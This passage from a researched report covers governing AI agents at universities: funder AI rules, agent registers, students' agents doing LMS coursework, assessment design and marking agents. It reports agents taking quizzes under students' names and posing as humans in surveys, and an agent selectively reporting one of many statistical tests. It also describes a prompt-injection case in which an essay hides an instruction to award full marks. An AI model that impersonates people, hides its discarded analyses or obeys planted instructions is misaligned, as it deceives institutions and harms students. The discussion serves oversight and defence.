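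Applicants also face rules on using AI. Since September 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' own ideas, and has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF* notes that UKRI, the UK's national research funder, has also issued guidance on AI in funding applications. Using the grant agent for budgets seems fairly safe under the NIH rule, but asking it to write the research plan as well would not be. The office should read each funder's rule before a round opens and record which sections the agent drafted.

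Kansas requires ethics board review of research on people, whether or not an agent is involved. Western University, in Canada, says that AI that processes participants' data may also need a technology risk assessment, to protect confidentiality and keep the promises made when participants consented. Suppose people agreed to be interviewed on the promise that "only the research team" would read the transcripts. If a researcher later wants an outside company's agent to code those transcripts, she should first ask the board to amend its approval, and may have to go back to the participants.

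Researchers are also responsible for analyses that an agent runs. Berkeley Lab holds them responsible for how they use AI tools and incorporate AI into their results. This responsibility can be hard to meet because an agent can try many analyses and report only one. If there is no real effect and the agent runs ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who sees only the significant result cannot tell that the agent ran other tests.

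Stanford asks people to document the model, its level of autonomy, the data it used and the human checks. For a statistical analysis, the researcher should also keep a record of every test the agent ran, including those it dropped, and choose the main test in advance where possible. Rerunning the saved code is a better check than asking the agent to repeat the work, because the agent might use a different method.

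### What has to change, and in what order

Universities divide these duties differently. At the University of Ottawa, the privacy, IT, archives and risk offices jointly issued the University of Ottawa's *Guidelines for acceptable use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot chat* (2026). Shared authorship is sensible, but each change still needs one office to lead it:

| Change | Lead office | Sign that it works |
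|---|---|---|
| Register of agents and owners | Identity team in central IT | Every running agent has an entry and a current owner |
| Clean data permissions | Registrar, personnel and finance, each for its own records | An ordinary staff login opens nothing it shouldn't |
| Reliable removal of old accounts | Identity team, using dates from personnel and the registrar | Access ends on the day a person leaves |
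| Shared test environment | Central IT | An agent can finish a whole task on invented records |
| Procurement terms | Purchasing, with security and legal staff | No department can buy or renew without them |
| Approval route for staff-built agents | Information security, with the privacy office | Staff get an answer within days |
| Trained reviewers with time allotted | Heads of department | Job plans include the hours |

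The register comes first because a university cannot restrict or remove an agent it has not listed. Blackwood describes an identity director who learned of an agent on her campus when a faculty member emailed to ask why it had stopped working. Albany's standard would require an agent's owner to be a full-time, paid member of staff, so a student who builds a useful agent would need a staff sponsor, who is likely to still be at the university the following year.

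Agents often inherit their users' access to data. UC Tech News' *AI-vengers, Assemble! AI Security Every Superhero Should Know* says that staff are often too permissive in what they share. An old spreadsheet of marks that everyone on campus can open may go unnoticed for years until someone asks an agent about a student listed in it.

The strongest objection to giving agents their own identities is likely to be that most campuses cannot yet close a departing person's account promptly, so agent identities would only add to the accounts they fail to close. Blackwood reports this objection and accepts that the typical institution has this problem. He replies that student and agent accounts require the same work, since each needs an entry in a register, a sponsor, a limited scope and a way to revoke it. He also says that universities have already deployed agents on borrowed credentials. If so,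 withholding identities would leave those agents in place but unidentified. In support, he cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of teams treated agents as having their own identities. That survey covered businesses, and QuickLaunch has products to sell, but Wharton also thinks that agents are probably using its systems undetected.

These are good reasons to start a register immediately, but not to create hundreds of permanent accounts on a campus that already loses track of accounts. Such a campus could list its existing agents, give each an end date, and withhold new standing access until its process for removing access works. It should also test that process on an agent with its own credentials, because disabling a person's login will not necessarily stop the agent.

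A shared test environment lets departments try out agents on invented student records and budgets, so that mistakes don't affect real ones. Copies of real records with the names removed are less safe, because a student who is the only one in a course from a particular country can still be identified. The approval office can also use the environment to examine how an agent behaves, rather than relying only on the builder's description.

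Purchasing terms should require the vendor to support the register, the logs and the removal of access. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance requires its security office to review a vendor's system whenever the product changes, particularly for a new model, and whenever the use changes significantly. This catches an agent that gains a new tool in an update, but forty vendor agents with an update every two months would need 240 reviews a year. A university may therefore have to reserve the full review for changes in access and run a standard set of tests for other changes.

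Getting approval has to be easier than going without it. At UC's central office, staff start a risk assessment by emailing the service desk with "AI Risk" in the subject line, according to UCOP (2025). Stanford sorts every agent before deployment by risk and by whether it is personal, internal or open to outsiders, which would let it approve low-risk personal agents quickly. Approval is also the time to settle whether employees can take agents they built to their next job, a question Jisc raises. The grant agent contains the office's procedures and partner contacts, so it should stay with the office.

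Reviewers come last in this order, but they must be ready before the first agent acts on real records. Wharton recommends training staff to recognise approval fatigue and requiring managers to allow time for careful checking. Suppose the grant office handles 200 applications a year, and officers spend 30 minutes on each checking the finished budget and 20 minutes checking the other decisions. Adding ten minutes a day for new messages brings the total to about 200 hours a year, or more than five working weeks. If the head of department has already promised those weeks as savings, the officers will have to approve budgets without reading them properly.

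## Agents in teaching and assessment

When the grant agent drafts a budget, the university mainly needs the budget to be right. But a student's essay is meant to develop the student's abilities and give the university evidence of them. If an agent writes the essay, the mark is no longer evidence about the student, however good the essay is.

### A student's agent inside a course

Universities run their courses on a learning management system (LMS), such as Canvas, Blackboard or Brightspace. Suppose a student asks an agent to finish this week's work in a history course. She gives it her password or lets it use a browser where she is already signed in. The agent opens her list of tasks, reads the set texts, writes a discussion post, answers a quiz and uploads an essay. The LMS receives the agent's clicks and text under her name.

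A learning management system (LMS) can record which pages a student's account opened, when, and for how long. It is odd for an account to open a long reading for four seconds and then pass a quiz on it, but a student who had downloaded the reading earlier would leave the same record. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) concedes that most agent activity is indistinguishable from a student's, and that no LMS vendor can reliably detect or block an agent.

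Software that calls the LMS directly, using an access token that the student creates, is easier to control. *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), guidance from California Virtual Campus, which provides online community-college courses, recommends that colleges stop issuing such tokens to students except when absolutely necessary. This does not stop agents that work in a browser.

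This is partly an access problem, because the agent can open everything the student can, including her classmates' posts. It also affects validity, which is how well a mark supports the conclusions people draw from it. Chatbots had already weakened validity, but a student who copies an assignment into a chatbot at least has to find it, while a student who uses an agent may never learn what the assignment was.

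### Tests, Einstein and reports from teachers

Educators demonstrated in 2025 that AI agents could do coursework in Canvas, a learning management system. The University of Missouri System describes a test by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent signed in to Canvas, looked up what was due, completed a quiz and submitted a short piece of writing. Anna Mills, a writing instructor, reports in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that Perplexity's Comet browser "jumped right into completing quizzes" in a free Canvas account. These tests do not show how often students use agents this way.

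In February 2026 a small company, Companion, launched an agent called Einstein. According to 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, its website promised that it would attend lectures, write papers and take tests in Canvas. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that the company toned down these promises after a backlash and removed the product on 26 February. Companion's chief executive, Advait Paliwal, said he had received a legal demand from the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name. He also told Inside Higher Ed that he had received a demand from Instructure, which owns Canvas, so it is unclear which demand led to the removal.

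It is also unclear how well Einstein worked. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race* quotes the computer scientist Nicholas Mattei, who doubted that the product was real but did not doubt the capability. Einstein also posed a security risk because students had to give the company access to their Canvas accounts. Damien Williams of the University of North Carolina told Times Higher Education that the same login details open students' email and financial-aid portals.

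By August, teachers across the United States were reporting agents in their online courses, according to *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. Most had inferred this from students' work, such as a polished paper full of references that nobody had asked for. Such a paper is a reasonable basis for talking to the student, but the student could have produced it with a chatbot rather than an agent. The report gives no estimate of how many students use agents.

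### What companies and academic bodies say

Blackboard wants agents to identify themselves through HTTP Message Signatures, a method that the IETF has proposed. An agent would attach a cryptographic signature to each request, and the learning management system would check the signature and record that an agent had acted. This would work well for agents from participating companies, but a missing signature would not prove that a person had done the work, because other developers' agents would not sign their requests.

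Perplexity told the New York Times that making agents identify themselves inside a learning management system would put students' privacy and security at risk. An agent's signature need not give the university more information about the student's identity, since she has already signed in, but it would reveal that she uses an agent, which matters if she uses one because of a disability. Google and OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's questions about agents posing as students.

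Perplexity made its Comet browser free for students in September 2025. When a student posted evidence of using it to cheat, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied "Absolutely don't do this" (Roytburg, 2025, *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI*). His reply instructed the student but placed no limit on the browser.

AI companies evidently have some control over whether their browser agents impersonate people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents on an online survey meant for people. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 trials, after finding in the consent form that the survey needed authentic human answers. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in seven of 30 trials. Agents may behave differently on coursework, and a later update may change the behaviour Gemini showed in February.

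Instructure has put more weight on teaching than on blocking agents. After Einstein appeared, Instructure staff told customers that they would rather support good assessment than try to outdo every cheating tool, and advised them to restrict access tokens. Instructure also announced in *Enforcing User-Agent Header for Canvas API Requests* that, from 20 June 2026, Canvas would reject direct software calls that did not name the software making them. Mills criticised the company for marking a request to block agents "Will not consider", but the label is not evidence that Instructure rejected the idea. The discussion under Yun Moh's *Block AI Agents from Logging in on Behalf of Students* shows that a moderator closed that copy of the request because Moh had submitted a newer one. Moh was worried about fraud by people who enrol under fake names and have agents submit work so that the accounts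 look like real students.

The Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents American teachers of languages and literature, issued a statement on agents in October 2025. According to the education writer Stephen Downes, it calls for institutions to be able to block agents when needed. It also warns of a loop in which AI writes an assignment, an agent submits the answer and AI marks it. In the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Matthew Kirschenbaum, who helped draft the statement, urges academics to join the committees that choose software and sign contracts. The American Association of University Professors found that most academics have little say in those decisions.

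The MLA's demand conflicts with Blackboard's account of what is technically possible. Mills, who also worked on the statement, argues that nobody should give up on technical barriers before the companies have seriously tried them. That seems a fair demand on AI companies, but a university that has to set assessments next term can't rely on them to meet it.

### Choosing an assessment

Universities have four main responses, and each protects something different:

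| Response | What a good mark shows | Staff time | Risk of false accusation | Access for disabled students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or detecting agents | Little, if some agents get through | Low until a student disputes a finding | High | Can disrupt or flag assistive software |
| Supervised exams | What the student can do alone in limited time | Rooms, invigilators and extra sittings | Low | Needs adjustments; travel excludes some |
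| Oral and staged work | That the student can explain and develop the work | High | Lower, but nerves can look like ignorance | Needs alternatives to live speech |
| Tasks that permit agents | That the student can direct and check an agent | Redesign and new marking criteria | Very low | Can help, if everyone has a suitable agent |

These are mostly judgements, because few measured comparisons exist. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT, 2026) spent five months on the subject and concluded that AI can already produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum. The committee considered most of these options, but its conclusions rest largely on listening sessions and surveys at one wealthy residential university.

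Most AI detectors examine text rather than agents. One is the service described in Copyleaks' *AI Changed the Classroom Overnight* (2026), which announces that Instructure has made Copyleaks its recommended partner for Canvas. MIT's committee recommends against relying on such tools, partly because they may mistake the writing of neurodivergent students and non-native English speakers for AI. With a 1% error rate, a student who honestly submits 40 pieces of work over a degree would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, so a few students whose style resembles AI would be accused repeatedly.

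Behaviour may be a better sign of agent use than text. The agents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* had distinctive patterns of input, and Blackboard has bought an app that learns how each student types. But a student's input pattern could also change if she starts to dictate her work, or if she has a disability that affects her hands more on some days than on others.

*Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) uses activity in the learning management system during the term to predict which students may cheat. It predicts an indicator that the researchers derived from behaviour, so an accurate prediction would not establish that anyone had cheated. A teacher could use the prediction to offer help early, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating.

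**Supervised exams.** Invigilators can largely rule out an agent in the room, which makes exams the strongest evidence of authorship. Exams are weaker evidence that a student can sustain a long piece of work, and MIT's committee warns that giving them more weight gives students less reason to put effort into difficult projects. Weekly tests would at least make one bad day matter less. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course that replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests and let students use AI to prepare.

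More than half of American students took at least one online class last year. Mills warns that any in-person requirement shuts out some of them, because jobs and family duties keep many away from campus. Mills adds that some students learn better online because of a disability. Marina Aminy, the director of California Virtual Campus, suggests offering a classroom exam on several days. Software that locks down a student's own computer would remove the need to travel, but MIT's committee found the current products buggy and too much like surveillance. According to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, the EU's AI Act classes exam monitoring as high-risk and bans emotion recognition in education.

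**Oral and staged work.** A teacher can ask a student why she chose a source, or review a plan and a draft before the final essay. MIT's committee recommends both methods and admits that they need more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes. A 15-minute conversation with each of 200 students takes 50 hours. Questioning a random fifth of them takes ten hours but leaves the other 160 students' marks unchecked by this method. The committee also suggests asking for a document's version history, which can show that an essay appeared within minutes. A normal-looking history is weaker evidence that the student wrote the essay, because it does not show who was typing.

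An agent could assess students by questioning them. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) tested such an agent for introductory physics, using scripted personas instead of real students. A strong persona scored 6 out of 6, while one that pasted in answers from AI or a textbook usually scored 0 or 1. In two runs, however, the persona that pasted answers scored 3, the same as one that began with the right answer and abandoned it when questioned. The platform's built-in integrity review rated every simulated cheater as honest. A separate review using an explicit rubric gave the honest personas 9 out of 10 and those relaying someone else's answers 1 or 2. Real students may behave less predictably than the scripted personas, so a teacher should hear an anxious student's explanation before deciding what a low score means.

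When a task allows agents, teachers don't have to prove that a student used one. MIT's committee notes that software-engineering students can now build nearly production-quality systems in a term. The finished system shows what the student and the agent achieved together, so the teacher has to mark the student's specification, tests and corrections separately. An agent could write those too, so the best check is a short supervised task. The university should also supply the agent, or students who can pay for a better one will have an advantage.

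A sensible course would combine these methods. Supervised work could establish what students know, a project could permit agents, and practice exercises could be ungraded, so that students gain nothing by having an agent do them. Each syllabus should state which rule applies to each task and why, since MIT's students found the current rules confusing.

### When the teacher uses an agent

Teachers are also getting agents inside the LMS, such as Instructure's IgniteAI Agent, which can generate rubrics (lists of marking criteria), review discussion posts and draft feedback. Sources disagree on whether it can grade. The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026) lists grading among the tasks that professors can delegate, while AI Productivity's *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading* reports that grading is blocked. A university should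 test this itself before switching the agent on. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes* (2026) state that the administrators' version is off by default for each account, but the permission to use it is on by default. Once someone enables the feature, administrators may have access that nobody granted them individually.

The MLA (2026) opposes handing assessment over to AI, arguing that automated marking undermines professional integrity, that the systems are not held accountable for mistakes and bias, and that they lack the experience to depart from the criteria when fairness requires it. In *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026), the MLA adds that teachers are pressured, and sometimes required, to use technology for feedback. The objection about accountability applies only if the university lets the software decide the mark. An academic who reads the work and signs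 the mark is still accountable for it, even if software drafted the comments, though a tired academic may sign without reading.

Marking also exposes an agent to manipulation. A student could hide an instruction in an essay telling the agent to award full marks. The agent reads files that students wrote and has access to their records, so if it can also change marks, it breaks Meta's Rule of Two. It should therefore be allowed to propose marks but not to enter them.

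Small marking errors matter most near a boundary such as the pass mark. Suppose an agent's marks are right on average but scatter around an academic's with a standard deviation of four points. With a pass mark of 40, a student whose work deserves 42 would fail about 31% of the time, even though the course-wide average would look accurate.

Course tasks could divide like this:

| Task | What the agent may do | What a named academic decides |
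|---|---|---|
| Course pages and reminders | Draft them and check links and dates | Whether to publish |
| Teaching materials and tests | Draft and criticise them | Whether they are correct and fair |
| Feedback on practice work | Send it, labelled as AI | What to do when a student questions it |
| Marks that count | Check for missing parts; propose comments | The mark, after reading the work |
| Extensions and disability adjustments | Gather the documents the student has agreed to share | The outcome, with the disability office |
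| Suspected misconduct | Organise evidence that staff have selected | Whether to refer the case; a panel decides it |
| Failing a course or leaving a degree | Nothing | The decision and the reasons |

In the course described in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning*, one agent writes a learning sheet and another criticises it. The instructor reviews everything before students see it, because they would otherwise learn any mistake hidden in a proof.

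MIT's committee strongly recommends that teachers disclose any use of AI in marking or feedback. Students there saw a double standard when teachers used AI but restricted students' use of it. The committee also suggests giving students an AI grader with the assignment so they can improve their work before a person marks it. Before students submit work that an agent will help mark, they should know what the agent will read, what it will propose, which academic decides the mark and whether the vendor keeps their work.

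A different academic should handle any appeal and mark the work before seeing the agent's proposal or the first mark. The university should keep the submission, the rubric, the agent's proposal and a record of the agent's version until the deadline for appeals has passed. A student accused of using an agent should get the evidence itself, time to answer it and a chance to explain her work, with adjustments if she is disabled. MIT's discipline committee does not accept a detector's output alone as sufficient evidence, which is a good minimum standard for any university.

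### Learning to supervise an agent

Some of today's students will work in places like the grant office, where they will have to check what agents produce. To notice that a budget uses last year's salary scale, they need to know how salary scales work and have built enough budgets to know which lines to check. Knowing how to prompt an agent will not help them with this. In the study of silent defects described earlier, advanced programmers did much better than beginners. MIT's committee asks whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand. Perhaps they don't, but they need enough practice without an agent to recognise when a program is wrong.

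Students need to practise delegation separately. MIT's committee wants them to learn how to specify a problem, how to verify an output and when not to use AI. A class could ask an agent for a grant budget, compare the result with the funder's call and work out which missing instruction caused each error. Students could then check the agent's permissions for gaps, such as the right to edit the partner list that the email rule depends on.

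Students also learn to judge work by doing research alongside people who are better at it. At MIT, 93% of undergraduates take part in undergraduate research, but some academics told the committee they were considering using agents as research assistants instead of students. That might save money on a project but remove some of the training that future supervisors of agents need.

In a 2025 survey, more than two-thirds of the MIT students who responded expected AI to be important in their careers, but only 25% thought the university was preparing them adequately to use it. These opinions do not measure whether anyone can supervise an agent. The silent-defect experiment came closer to measuring that, but it was not a course.

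A course could measure this skill by having each student review ten budgets from an agent at the start and end of term, five of them with a planted error. The score would be the share of faulty budgets the student repaired minus the share of correct ones she rejected. A student who repaired four of the five faulty budgets and rejected one correct one would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while one who approved everything would score zero. The errors at the end should be of a different kind from those at the start. Otherwise, students could improve their scores just by learning to check for one kind of error, such as a wrong salary scale.
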